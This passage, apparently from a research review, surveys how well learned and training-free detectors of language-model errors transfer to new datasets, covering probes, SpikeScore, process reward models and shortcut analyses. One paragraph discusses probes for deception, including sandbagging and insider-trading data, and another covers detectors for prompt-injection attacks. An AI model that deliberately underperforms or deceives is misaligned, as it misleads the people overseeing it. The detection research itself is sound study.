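In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, Deng, Fang and colleagues compared twelve detectors on six datasets:

- TriviaQA and CoQA;
- CommonsenseQA, multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge;
- Belebele, multiple-choice questions about short passages in many languages;
- Math, problems from mathematics competitions;
- SVAMP, simple arithmetic word problems.

The experiments used two Llama models and two Qwen3 models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. Most datasets had 2,000 training and 1,000 test examples.

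Their main table gives one average per row of the train-by-test table instead of all its cells. Each column names the training set, and the number below it is the mean AUROC on the other five datasets. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Detector | TriviaQA | CommonsenseQA | Belebele | CoQA | Math | SVAMP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.614 | 0.522 | 0.507 | 0.636 | 0.600 | 0.579 | 0.576 |
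| Semantic-entropy probe | 0.542 | 0.510 | 0.500 | 0.522 | 0.542 | 0.553 | 0.528 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.662 | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.662 | 0.681 | 0.667 | 0.670 |
| EigenScore | 0.695 | 0.690 | 0.704 | 0.688 | 0.704 | 0.698 | 0.696 |
| SpikeScore | 0.765 | 0.745 | 0.772 | 0.858 | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.786 |

EigenScore is a training-free detector that measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers differ. EigenScore and semantic entropy beat the two ordinary probes in every column, and also have higher averages with the other three models. PRISM and ICR Probe, two learned detectors designed to transfer better, did well, averaging 0.703 and 0.744 respectively.

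The training-free rows vary, even though these methods have no training set, because Deng and colleagues left the same dataset out of every method's average to keep the comparison fair. Semantic entropy's score of 0.681 under "Math" is its average on the five other datasets. This is its highest average because its lowest score, 0.614, was on Math itself. The omissions don't affect the last column, because each dataset is missing from exactly one of the six averages. Semantic entropy's overall figure of 0.670 is therefore also its plain average over the six datasets.

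### The reversal of rank

The training-free detectors' scores of 0.670 and 0.696 are both in-domain and transfer scores. Deng and colleagues write that trained detectors generally do better in-domain than training-free ones, but they show the probes' in-domain scores only in charts.

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, give figures for a similar model, Llama-3-8B, on four question-answering datasets. Perplexity is the training-free detector that both papers include:

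| Detector | In-domain, Yang and colleagues | After transfer, Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.743 | 0.576 |
| Semantic-entropy probe | 0.706 | 0.528 |
| Perplexity | 0.652 | 0.643 |

Perplexity ranks last in-domain but first after transfer, because both probes lose more than 0.15 while its own score hardly changes. The two columns differ in their datasets as well as their test design, since only TriviaQA appears in both.

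Yang and colleagues also ran their own transfer test, in which SAPLMA fell less, to 0.678. That is still about the same as the average for length-normalised entropy, another training-free score, in their main results. The smaller fall may be due to the choice of datasets. Yang and colleagues' four datasets all involve short factual questions, and two of them, HaluEval and HotpotQA, share a source of questions, whereas Deng and colleagues' six range from trivia to competition mathematics.

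The semantic-entropy probe learns to predict semantic entropy from the hidden state of one answer, which avoids the need to sample several. On new datasets, semantic entropy itself scored 0.670 and the probe scored 0.528. Semantic entropy is calculated the same way for every dataset, so a change in the labelling rule can't explain the probe's lower score. More likely, the relation the probe had learned between hidden states and semantic entropy did not hold on the new data.

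### SpikeScore

Deng and colleagues' detector, SpikeScore, also relies on a probe trained on one dataset, but it uses the probe's scores differently than SAPLMA does.

After the model has answered a question, a program continues the conversation with standard prompts such as "Reflect on what you've said so far." This produces 20 answers, including the original one, and a SAPLMA probe scores each of them. SpikeScore is the largest second-order difference in this series,

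max |S(k+1) − 2S(k) + S(k−1)|

where S(k) is the probe's score for the k-th answer. A steady rise such as 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 gives 0. A sudden jump and return, such as 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, gives |0.2 − 1.6 + 0.2| = 1.2.

The idea is that a model changes its position more abruptly when its first answer was wrong. In one example, someone waters cacti every 9 days and feeds them every 60, and last did both on a Tuesday. Asked for the weekday when both tasks will next fall on the same day, the model answered Saturday. Many turns later it corrected an arithmetic slip and changed its answer to Sunday, which is right, but in the next turn it went back to Saturday.

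If an unfamiliar topic raises the probe's score by the same amount in every turn, SpikeScore's second-order differences stay the same, but SAPLMA's score rises because it uses only the first answer. This could help explain how the same kind of probe can average 0.576 by itself and 0.786 as part of SpikeScore.

Much of SpikeScore's improvement comes from the conversation rather than from training. When Deng and colleagues replaced the trained probe with perplexity, SpikeScore still averaged 0.716 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.643 for perplexity alone. With a training-free measure of reasoning depth, it averaged 0.760, which was 0.026 below the version with the trained probe. The probe's advantage is small, but the order was the same for all four models, so a learned component can remain useful on unfamiliar data.

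SpikeScore also did well when the model answered from retrieved text. The probe was trained only on CoQA, and Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from TriviaQA and RAGTruth using four passages that a search program had selected. SpikeScore reached 0.795 on TriviaQA and 0.815 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.709 and 0.697 for EigenScore and about 0.60 on both for SAPLMA.

Deng and colleagues support these results with a theorem. Let δ be the average SpikeScore of wrong answers divided by that of right answers, r the corresponding ratio of standard deviations, and c the standard deviation for right answers divided by their average. Then a random wrong answer has a higher SpikeScore than a random right one with a probability of at least

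(δ − 1)² / ((r² + 1)c² + (δ − 1)²)

In Deng and colleagues' experiments, δ was above 2, r at most 2.5 and c at most 0.2, which gives a lower bound of 0.775. But they measured these quantities on labelled answers from a mixture of the test datasets. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a new dataset will have similar values, and they note that individual datasets can fall below the bound.

SpikeScore's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. To check one answer, the model must write 19 more, each after processing a longer conversation. Shorter conversations need less computation, but AUROC usually keeps rising until turn 15 or 20. Unlike an ordinary probe, SpikeScore also can't be used to warn a user while the model is still writing.

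### Better than chance, but no better than token probabilities

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) showed why an AUROC clearly above 0.5 is too low a standard for successful transfer. This standard was common before these studies.

They trained linear probes on ten datasets, which included trivia, mathematics, film reviews and tests of common sense. Each probe could use the hidden state at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a long reply about the capital of Connecticut. Their strongest training-free baseline used the same words. It took the lowest logit among them, a logit being the raw score that a model gives a token before converting it to a probability. These are in-domain AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

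| Detector | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

When Orgad and colleagues tested the probes on other datasets, the probes rarely scored higher than the baseline did on the same dataset. Most of their scores were still above 0.5, which by itself seemed to confirm earlier claims that models have a single, universal representation of truth.

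Suppose a probe trained on another dataset scores 0.70 on TriviaQA. That is 0.20 better than guessing, so the probe has learned something that transfers. But the baseline scores 0.75 there without any labels, so a developer would be worse off using the probe. The comparison also suggests a simpler explanation for the transfer than a universal representation of truth. A model computes its logits from its hidden states, so a probe can detect how certain the model was, and certainty helps predict errors on many datasets.

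The subtraction doesn't prove that the probes did this. Two detectors can have the same AUROC but catch different errors, in which case combining them would help. Testing the combination on a new dataset could show whether it does.

Two choices made the probes look better than they were. Orgad and colleagues picked the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset, which leaks information. They also reported the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a probe with a reversed ranking counted as successful. This measure can't fall below 0.5, and even a useless probe will usually score slightly higher. The probes rarely beat the baseline despite both advantages, which strengthens the negative result.

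Probes transferred better between some datasets that need similar skills. These included datasets that test recall of facts, such as TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and some that test common sense. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models represent truth in several ways, depending on the skill involved.

Later work has mostly agreed that the baseline is strong. *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training-free score based on logits that consistently did better than probes across datasets. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) tested a learned detector, GURI, on answers from a model it had not been trained on. GURI beat that model's own confidence in 17 of 18 transfers when the dataset stayed the same, but did not beat it on average when the dataset also changed. Part of this drop may be because only some of the datasets supplied a source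 text.

### Two recent checks

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tried to improve linear probes by adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input. They trained these vectors together with the probe and kept the model fixed. The method clearly helped in-domain for eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For example, it raised the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.856 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA.

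Their out-of-domain test used Gemma 3 12B and three datasets, training on two and testing on the third. It is therefore a small leave-one-dataset-out test, and its detectors had slightly more variety than in single-source transfer:

| Held-out dataset | Linear probe | Prompt Embedding Probe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| GSM8K | 0.568 | 0.516 |

Training on a second dataset was evidently not enough. The three datasets require very different answers: a short phrase for TriviaQA, a single letter for MedQA and a worked solution for GSM8K. Mrykhin and Malykh regard only the improvement on TriviaQA as meaningful. But that comparison includes no training-free detector, so the score of 0.625 may still be lower than token probabilities would give.

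The other check, a 2026 recalculation, concerns probes for deception, where the labels mark dishonest replies rather than mistaken ones. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for Llama-3.3-70B, and the recalculation obtained exactly the same figures from Apollo's released scores. It then applied a similar method to five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three of Apollo's datasets. These contain the 70B model's replies in role-play, simulated insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

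In-domain, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Over the 30 transfers, six for each model, it was 0.468, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging did much worse than guessing. They scored between 0.157 and 0.273 with all five models, so they usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The other 25 transfers averaged 0.52.

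On Orgad and colleagues' measure, the 0.157 would have counted as 0.843, one of the best transfers in the table. Reversing the probe's scores would make the probe useful on the sandbagging data, but a developer would need labelled examples from that dataset to know to reverse them.

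## Step checkers trained on mathematics

A process reward model (PRM) is a learned detector that scores each step of a worked solution. Most released PRMs were trained only on mathematics problems, some on more than 800,000 labelled solutions. They therefore show how detectors perform when training data is plentiful but covers only one subject.

### How a process reward model works

A PRM is usually a language model, often with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned as a classifier. It takes the text of the question and the solution up to a given step, and scores that step from 0 to 1. Because it doesn't use the activations of the model that wrote the solution, it can check solutions from any model.

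The step labels can come from people. For the dataset PRM800K, annotators judged the steps of model-written solutions to competition problems from the MATH collection. For another PRM, Math-Shepherd, the labels come from sampling instead. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the label depends on the fraction of continuations that reach the correct final answer. If six of eight do, the fraction is 0.75.

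Sampling can mislabel a step because models sometimes reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts checked solutions whose final answers were correct. They found errors in 3.5% of the solutions to GSM8K's school problems and 51.8% of the solutions to Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems.

A program finds the first error by taking the first step that the checker scores below a threshold. ProcessBench tests this on 3,400 solutions. It ignores later errors because it is hard to say whether a step is wrong when it follows correctly from an earlier wrong value. Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of faulty solutions in which the checker identifies the first error, and the share of correct solutions that it passes. A checker with accuracies of 40% and 90% scores 2 × 40 × 90 / (40 + 90) ≈ 55.

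A PRM can also choose among several solutions to one question. A solution's score is usually its lowest step score. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while a fourth gives 15 and scores 0.9. Majority voting, which needs no checker, picks 12. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and also picks 12, by 1.0 to 0.9. Best-of-N picks 15 because that solution has the highest score, so this method depends most on the checker.

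### Harder mathematics

Many PRMs were trained on problems from GSM8K and MATH. ProcessBench adds harder problems from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, so it can raise the difficulty without changing the subject. Zheng and colleagues compared PRMs with critic models, which are general language models prompted to find the first error. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
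|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (sampled labels) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, prompted | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |

The checker trained on PRM800K scored 24 points lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. The prompted 72-billion-parameter model, which had no training on step labels, fell by the same amount, so difficulty alone can explain a drop of this size. Skywork fell by 50 points, but Zheng and colleagues had set its threshold on GSM8K. That threshold favours its GSM8K score and may not suit the other datasets.

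The checkers in the third and fourth rows are based on the same language model. Training on PRM800K raised its score by 41 points on GSM8K and 32 on Omni-MATH, so most of the gain remained on harder problems. The trained model still scored below the best critics, including the reasoning model o1-mini, which scored 82.4 on Omni-MATH.

Zheng and colleagues suspect that the other PRMs did worse than the one trained on human labels because they were trained on sampled labels. The error rates above make this plausible, but the PRMs also differ in their underlying language models, and Math-Shepherd's is not specialised in mathematics.

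### Law, biology and logic

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B wrote solutions to about 150 questions per subject. The table gives the accuracy of majority voting over 16 solutions and the points gained by weighting the votes with a checker's scores. The paper's own checker, also called VersaPRM, is a mathematics PRM trained further on all 14 subjects.

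| Subject | Majority voting | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +4.80 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Economics | 62.00% | +0.53 | +2.27 |
| Biology | 75.38% | +0.31 | +4.62 |
| Law | 35.93% | +0.35 | +7.93 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.20 | +1.47 |

A checker that gave every solution the same score would gain 0. The mathematics checker gained less than one question in 150 in each of economics, biology, law and history, so its scores were almost useless there. With best-of-N, the mathematics PRMs did not beat majority voting outside mathematics.

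These results help to distinguish the effect of an unfamiliar subject from the effect of harder problems. Economics was about as hard for Llama as mathematics, and biology was easier, yet the mathematics checker helped only in mathematics. Law was much harder, but VersaPRM's gain on the same law solutions shows that they contained errors a checker could detect.

A 2026 benchmark measures the detection of first errors directly. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, collected 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning, and had people mark the first error in each. They scored checkers in the same way as ProcessBench:

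| Checker | ProcessBench (mathematics) | LSR-Ben (average of nine areas) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 59.3 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted, with extended reasoning | 75.7 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 79.8 | 55.4 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, prompted | 83.4 | 63.8 |

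Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 14 points higher than the prompted Qwen3-8B in mathematics and 8 points lower outside it. But prompting is not always better, since Llama-3.3-70B scored 22.3 on LSR-Ben, lower than all three mathematics PRMs in the table.

The fairest comparison is with Qwen3-8B when it reasons at length before answering, because it is similar in size to the PRM and about as good at mathematics. Its score fell by 36 points and the PRM's by 47. Qwen3-8B was never trained as a checker, yet its fall was about three-quarters as large as the PRM's, which suggests that errors in LSR-Ben are harder to find. The other 11 points are a rough estimate of how much of the PRM's fall came from training on one subject. The true figure could be higher, since Qwen3's general training may also have favoured mathematics.

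Threshold shifts can't explain the whole fall. Universal-PRM-7B still lost 49 points when Sun and colleagues chose a new threshold for it in each area from 40 labelled solutions.

Length is another possible cause. LSR-Ben's solutions average 13.7 steps and ProcessBench's 7.1, and each extra step is another chance for a false alarm. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, its chance of passing a sound solution is 0.95⁷ = 0.70 at seven steps and 0.95¹⁴ = 0.49 at fourteen. On faulty solutions, however, the four best PRMs missed the first error in 53% of cases and flagged a step too early in 23%, so false alarms were not the main problem. The four best prompted models missed the first error in 27% of cases.

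The PRMs missed factual errors most often, 67% of the time, compared with 55% for calculation errors. Mathematics solutions probably contain few factual errors to learn from. But VersaPRM, which was trained on subjects such as history and health, missed 70% of factual errors, so some checkers may lack the relevant factual knowledge.

### Probes trained only on mathematics

*Reasoning with Confidence* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) adapted UHead, the attention-based detector in ProbeDrift, to score reasoning steps, and called the result an uncertainty head. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026) added a version that reads hidden states. Both versions have fewer than 10 million parameters.

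The training data was about 32,000 solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote for PRM800K's problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B itself labelled the steps, with the reference answer at hand. The tests covered mathematics, planning (trips, meetings and calendars) and general-knowledge questions. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, as in UHead's original tests. These are averages over the datasets in each group, for probes trained on Qwen3-8B's own labels:

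| Detector | Mathematics | Planning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| MSP | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Probe on attention and token probabilities | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

Here the trained detectors still clearly outperformed token probabilities in subjects they were not trained on, unlike the probes on ProbeDrift's short answers. One reason may be that reasoning steps are longer than those answers, and MSP tends to be weak on longer text. Transfer was also easier for the probes than the change of subject suggests, because the same model wrote all the solutions in the same format, with one step per line.

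The lead disappeared when the task was to choose among solutions. On the five planning and general-knowledge datasets, a single answer from Qwen3-8B was right 43.3% of the time on average. Best-of-N selection gave these results:

- MSP: 47.4%
- the best uncertainty head: 47.1%
- the solution with the fewest steps: 47.0%
- the better of the two hidden-state probes: 46.4%
- the best of six large PRMs: 45.2%

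The 2026 paper leaves MSP out of this comparison because MSP had done badly at detecting wrong steps. But its detection score was computed over steps pooled from many questions, so it is a poor measure of how well MSP would choose among solutions to a single question.

MSP ranked first only because of its result on trip planning, where it reached 20.6% and the large PRMs reached at most 9.7%. Choosing the plan with the fewest steps reached 23.4%, so MSP may have done well there by favouring short plans. On the other four datasets, MSP and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B both averaged about 54%, and the uncertainty head trained on Qwen3-8B's own labels averaged 56%.

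With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the ranking also changed outside mathematics. The best PRM selected correct solutions to 69.8% of mathematics problems, compared with 64.2% for MSP. On general knowledge, MSP scored 55.3%, the best PRM 53.0%, and the probe 48.9%.

The trained checkers did better against majority voting than they had in the MMLU-Pro test. On ScienceQA, for example, voting among Qwen3-8B's answers gave 92.5%, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and one of the probes each reached 96.9%.

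### Training on several subjects

VersaPRM narrowed the gap on MMLU-Pro. Outside mathematics, it gained 3.68 points over majority voting, compared with 0.71 for Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM. But Zeng and colleagues trained it on up to 500 other questions from each of the 14 subjects tested, with solutions by the same Llama model used in the test, so its 7.93-point gain in law is an in-domain result.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether VersaPRM had learned only the format of MMLU-Pro questions by training one checker on the mathematics questions alone and another on a random mix of the same size. The checker trained on the mix did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so the variety of subjects mattered as well as the format. However, the mix included the subjects in the test, and the researchers did not train a checker with one subject left out.

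LSR-Ben comes closer to such a test, because its logic problems come from datasets outside MMLU-Pro. VersaPRM averaged 37 on these problems, compared with 26 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. In the four sciences, which VersaPRM had trained on, it averaged 30 to the other checker's 28, and scored lower than that checker in physics and chemistry. Training on several subjects seems to help with unfamiliar problems too, but some of the difference may come from the different language models the two checkers started from. VersaPRM did no better than a prompted Qwen3-8B.

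Adding data from one well-chosen subject may also help. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, added automatically labelled planning problems to mathematics data, and their checkers improved in biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic. On LSR-Ben, their checker scored 28.8, only 2.3 points more than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and it did not get worse at mathematics. Transfer into mathematics is also weak. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), training on 20,000 symbolic reasoning problems raised a model's ProcessBench score from 4.1 to only 19.2.

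*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that step labels may help only in mathematics. There, a checker trained on step labels (a PRM) chose better solutions than one trained only on whether the final answer was right. When both were trained on MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, they did about equally well. Lee and colleagues point to noisy labels as one cause, because a language model labels the steps in most subjects. Zeng and colleagues had estimated that about 75% of their training solutions were labelled correctly.

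Low scores outside mathematics are not always a failure of transfer, because a checker can score poorly even on the kind of data it was trained on. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter PRM trained on labelled MMLU-Pro solutions scored an F1 of only 49.5 on new solutions from the same dataset.

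## Why a detector fails on a new dataset

Classifiers trained on SQuAD itself found usable information in the model's activations about its errors on that dataset. This counts against the explanation that a detector fails on a new dataset because the activations there contain no such information.

Four explanations have some support, and they call for different repairs:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
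|---|---|
| The detector relies on shortcuts | Removing the shortcuts raises scores on new datasets |
| The model encodes correctness differently in each task | No mix of other tasks yields a detector that works on the new one |
| A shared signal exists, but the training data can't single it out | More varied training data yields a detector that works on datasets left out of training |
| "Wrong" means different things in the two datasets | Relabelling the same answers by another rule changes the score |

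More than one of these can be true of the same detector.

### Shortcuts

The most detailed search for shortcuts concerns Fomin's detectors for malicious prompts, which scored much lower on held-out datasets than in cross-validation. A detector can exploit a prompt's source only if it can recognise that source, and the sources were easy to recognise. A logistic regression on a prompt's last-layer hidden state identified which of 18 datasets the prompt came from 89.1% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. Using sparse autoencoder features instead raised this to 96.6%.

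To find out which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin retrained the detector without each dataset in turn and compared the weights. The retention score of feature j is

r_j = min over i of w_j(without D_i) / w_j

where w_j is the feature's weight after training on all datasets and w_j(without D_i) is its weight after training on all but D_i. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0. Without Enron the weight is 1.9, without Dolly 2.1, and without Mosscap 0.3. The ratios are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.15, so the retention score is 0.15, and the feature owes most of its weight to Mosscap. A score near 1 means that no single dataset matters much. A negative score means that the weight changes sign when some dataset is missing.

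Fomin called a feature a shortcut if it scored below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Most of the shortcuts came from datasets with only one class, including six from Mosscap.

A feature can have a low retention score because it is a shortcut or because the remaining datasets don't cover the attacks it detects. For example, only InjecAgent has attacks hidden in the output of software tools. A feature that responds to these attacks might lose its weight when InjecAgent is left out, even though it is a genuine sign of an attack.

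Removing shortcuts did not improve transfer on average. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features from the Llama detector, the average AUROC on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUROC rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Other features evidently carried much the same information, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the poor transfer.

Fomin tested a more drastic intervention. Before training the detector, he removed the 16 directions in the hidden states that best identify the datasets. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02 on average. The effect of removing the dataset directions ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail to a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. These directions also accounted for 9.2% of the detector's weights, compared with the 0.4% expected for random directions.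 Information about which dataset an example came from thus overlaps with information about attacks. For example, an instruction hidden in an email is typical of LLMail and is also an attack.

This was one of seven standard repairs that Fomin tried:

| Repair | Change on held-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Training against a classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 dataset-identifying directions | −1.75 |
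| Giving every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Giving every category of attack the same weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Removing the 22 shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

Fomin compares these changes with the 8.4-point gap in AUROC, although they appear to be changes in accuracy. They are small by either measure. Fomin tried only a limited range of settings, so a better-tuned version might have a larger effect.

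### Training labels that make shortcuts less useful

Another approach keeps the detector's features but changes what it predicts. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, collected a model's answers to TriviaQA questions and added the word "True" or "False" after each. The probe had to predict whether the added word was accurate, so "True" after a right answer and "False" after a wrong one get the same label, and the other two combinations get the opposite label. With equal numbers of all four combinations, the length or style of an answer by itself no longer predicts the label.

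They compared this probe with an ordinary one, trained to predict correctness from the end of the answer. Both were small neural networks trained only on TriviaQA. HaluEval supplied only its questions, so the models wrote their own answers, and PopQA asks about obscure people and things. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Test dataset | Ordinary labels | Four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | TriviaQA | 0.769 | 0.759 |
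| | HaluEval | 0.654 | 0.745 |
| | PopQA | 0.541 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.687 |
| | HaluEval | 0.694 | 0.710 |
| | PopQA | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.615 | 0.732 |
| | HaluEval | 0.607 | 0.678 |
| | PopQA | 0.585 | 0.573 |

With Gemma and Llama, the new labels lowered the score on TriviaQA and raised it on the other two datasets, as one would expect if the ordinary probe used shortcuts. The Qwen results are less informative because the ordinary probe was already much worse on TriviaQA.

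The cause of the improvement is still uncertain. The two probes also read different tokens, as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge. The new labels also still allow shortcuts, although Bhandari and colleagues claim that the labels eliminate them by construction. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long answers are wrong. Length alone is then useless for predicting agreement, but the rule "short and True, or long and False" is still correct 70% of the time. A neural network like theirs can learn such a rule.

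A direct check is to train a separate classifier on the suspected shortcuts. *Masked by Consensus* did something similar with another model's activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a logistic regression on features of the question, such as its year, subject, length and keywords. A probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats this baseline. The paper's main example is a test that mixes easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data ends. A probe can score well on this test by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Adding obscure questions about older events, which the model also gets wrong, breaks the association between recent dates and errors.

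If shortcuts cause the failure, the most promising fix is to collect training data with both right and wrong outputs from every source and in every format. Removing features after collection has helped little so far.

### Different encodings in different tasks

A probe that doesn't rely on shortcuts could still fail if the model represents "this answer is right" differently for arithmetic and for trivia. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on seven datasets: three on factual recall, two on mathematics, one on biology and one on reading. They also count TriviaQA as reading comprehension, but its probes behaved like those for factual recall. A linear probe has one weight for each activation, so it can be treated as a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they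 coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

For Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of probes had a similarity below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and NQ, two sets of factual questions, had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well to each other. Across all pairs, similarity correlated with transfer at 0.59, so it explained about 35% of the variation in transfer. A map of the hidden states showed separate clusters for most tasks, but right and wrong answers were much less visibly separated.

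Azizian and colleagues then tested whether the probes already trained on the other six tasks could be combined to work on the seventh. They used labelled answers from the seventh task to find the best weighted sum of the six probes' directions. This sum did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task, which suggests that part of the useful direction can't be built from the other six. However, a classifier with six adjustable weights would probably do worse than one with 3,584 anyway.

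They also trained sparse probes, which give most activations a weight of zero. For most pairs of tasks, fewer than 15% of the selected activations overlapped. This is limited evidence of separate encodings, because the low overlap is partly a product of the method. Sparse training picks somewhat arbitrarily among activations that carry similar information. Vaddi and Vaddi measured this effect in their neuron-based detectors by retraining each one on the same data with a different random seed. On average, only 47% of the neurons chosen in either run were chosen in both.

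Vaddi and Vaddi interpret their results as a sign that models make errors through different neurons in each domain. But some pairs of domains transferred better than others. A detector trained on legal cases scored 0.698 on school science, and one trained on school science scored 0.722 on legal cases. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both domains require structured logical reasoning. Both datasets are also multiple-choice tests, which could explain the transfer just as well.

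Some of their detectors did worse than guessing. With Nemotron-4B, a detector trained to find errors in answers about vulnerable code scored 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that neurons associated with errors in one domain are associated with correct answers in the other. The answer format could also explain the score, because both tasks ask for a choice between two options. If a model says "yes" too often in one task and "no" too often in the other, a detector that recognises only the answer given will tend to flag correct answers as errors in the second task. Some of the test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 answers.

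When Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the selected neurons in three models, the error rate in the same domain changed by only 0.19 percentage points. The neurons help predict errors but don't seem to cause them, so finding different neurons in each domain doesn't show that the errors come from separate mechanisms.

ProbeDrift offers another view of the same problem. Stacey and colleagues compressed each hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B into two numbers, chosen to predict AlignScore as well as possible on the training data, and plotted the test answers. After in-domain training, good and bad answers formed partly separate groups, which merged as the training data became less similar. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual quality on the test data:

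| Test dataset | In-domain | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| PubMedQA | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

The leave-one-out model reached a correlation of 0.62 on its own training data, so a poor fit does not explain its failure on PubMedQA. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the relation between hidden states and correctness changes from one dataset to another. The plots support that conclusion but can't show why the relation changes, and on PubMedQA the labels matter a great deal.

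If each task has its own encoding, developers need labelled examples from every task they care about. Without those examples, they can at least set a cautious threshold. Azizian and colleagues used conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from labelled answers so that no more than a chosen share of wrong answers, in this case 30%, pass as right. On unseen tasks, the ordinary threshold let through 34% of wrong answers on average. The standard conformal method let through 25% on average, but more than 30% on some tasks. A stricter version let through 9%, but it recognised only 24% of the right answers.

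### A shared direction that one dataset cannot identify

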